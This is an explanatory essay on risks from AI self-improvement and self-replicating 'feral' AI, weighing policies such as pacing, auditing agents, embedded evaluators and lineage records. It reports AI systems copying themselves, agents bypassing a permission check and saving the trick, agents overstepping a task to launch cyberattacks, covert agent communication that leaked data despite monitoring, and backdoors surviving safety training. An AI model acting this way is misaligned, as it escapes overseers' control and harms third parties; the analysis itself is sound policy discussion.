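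Boudry points out that no AI has yet evolved in the wild. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding tests that people chose determine which agents reproduce. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry accepts that "feral" AI, which reproduces without human supervision, will plausibly appear at some point.

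He doubts that feral AI would end civilisation. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved too quickly for anyone to respond. His reassurance therefore depends on there not being a break. Parasites also do sometimes wipe out their hosts, and biologists blame one fungus for the extinction of dozens of amphibian species.

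### Faults that outlive their source

A fault can also spread through generations without giving its carriers any advantage. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and does not save it, while the other gets a high score for finishing the task and saves the trick as a reusable skill. Later agents use the skill, and a new model learns from records of their work. By then, deleting the original skill no longer removes the behaviour.

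Separate experiments support parts of this chain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, though nobody could have detected the preference by reading the numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models didn't share a base model, so it matters most within one laboratory's line of models. Other researchers planted hidden harmful behaviour in a model and found that it survived later safety training. Gong and colleagues caution that such studies don't necessarily show risks building up over rounds of self-improvement.

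The risk depends on the number of updates as well as the time they take. If each update has a 5 percent chance of adding a lasting fault that the tests miss, 20 updates have a 64 percent chance of adding at least one, whether they take 20 weeks or 20 years. A slower process is safer only if people use the time between updates to look for faults and can still trace what each model inherited.

### What speed and concentration add

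Ord gives several reasons why accelerating AI through RSI could be extremely dangerous:

- Capabilities would probably advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond.
- Each release would be a larger jump, so people couldn't learn from the harm that systems of intermediate ability cause.
- A company a few months ahead would have a bigger advantage, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.
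- A single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every later one.

Faster progress would make the jumps between models larger, unless companies also released models more often. The claim about safety research is less certain, because AI could speed up that research too. Legislation and public debate would be much harder to speed up.

An AI could deliberately corrupt its successors even if progress were slow, but only if it helped build all of them and nobody checked its work. Spreading development across many companies would make such corruption harder and reduce the danger of a single winner. But even if Hanson is right that a sudden speed-up would be widely shared, the jumps would still be large and society would have little time to respond.

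### What each side recommends

Evans and colleagues want institutions in which AI agents check one another. The usual way to align a model is to have people rate its answers. They compare this to a parent correcting a child and think it can't work for billions of agents. A court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined roles no matter who fills them, and Evans and colleagues want similar roles for agents. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for bias. They warn that expecting a single supermind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist".

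People who fear a break mainly make recommendations about pace. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set capability levels and bans on some kinds of RSI. An open letter in July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

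The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement. Amodei isn't proposing to halt training. He thinks even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

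The evolutionary argument has led to its own proposals. Szathmáry and his co-authors want people to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would regulate systems by their capacity to evolve, as well as by how capable or deceptive they are. They would check whether a system can copy itself, pass on changes, produce variants, come under selection and act on the outside world. They also want developers to keep lineage records of the prompts, memories, tools and merged models that go into each agent.

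### Each policy under the opposite assumption

| Policy | If there is a break | If change is gradual and distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that check each other | Weak if one company's models outclass every checker | Useful if the checkers are independent |
| Evaluators inside companies | Can see danger before release | Can find inherited faults, but only where they have access |
| A slower frontier | Gives safety work time to catch up | Lets less careful rivals catch up unless they slow down too |
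| Lineage records | Show how much AI contributed to its successor | Help trace a fault to its descendants |
| A ban on releasing self-replicating agents | Closes one route of escape | Helps prevent uncontrolled evolution |
| Central control of all copying | Concentrates power further | Selects for escape unless it is complete |

Checks between agents could fail even without a break. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could shop around for a better rating. Companies that choose their own auditing agents would have the same incentive to pick lenient ones. The agents might also cooperate with each other. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents developed covert ways to communicate and leaked confidential information, despite explicit rules and monitoring of their messages. Auditing agents would need to come from different developers,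 and someone other than the audited company should choose and pay for them.

Pacing depends heavily on who takes part. Hendrycks's argument suggests that if one company slows down alone, less careful companies will gain customers and influence. Amodei recognises that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. That support was missing in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

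Elon Musk suggested an easier version, in which companies continue research but withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This could keep dangerous products off the market, but it would do little to prevent a break, because the research loop would continue inside the laboratory. The public would also learn even less from intermediate systems.

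Central control of copying is meant to stop uncontrolled evolution, but it would give whoever held it much of the power that people fear a winning company would gain. It may also no longer be possible, since anyone can already download and copy capable models. By its supporters' own argument, incomplete control would favour the systems best at evading it.

Embedded evaluators make sense under both views, because a dangerous jump or an inherited fault would appear inside a company before outsiders could see it. The evaluators would need the right to publish what they find, which METR didn't fully have at Anthropic, and they would miss anything that happened outside the companies that let them in. Lineage records could cover more developers, but only if somebody checked them. Laboratories that use AI to improve AI should also keep the final tests out of the AI's reach, since otherwise a faulty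 system could help approve its own successors.

The ban on releasing self-replicating agents has unusually broad support. Müller and colleagues justify acting early by the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this principle ignores lost benefits, and blames it for avoidable deaths from opposition to nuclear power and from delays to a COVID vaccine, but he still supports the ban. Banning these agents would sacrifice far fewer benefits than slowing all AI research, because few useful products need to copy themselves onto other people's computers.
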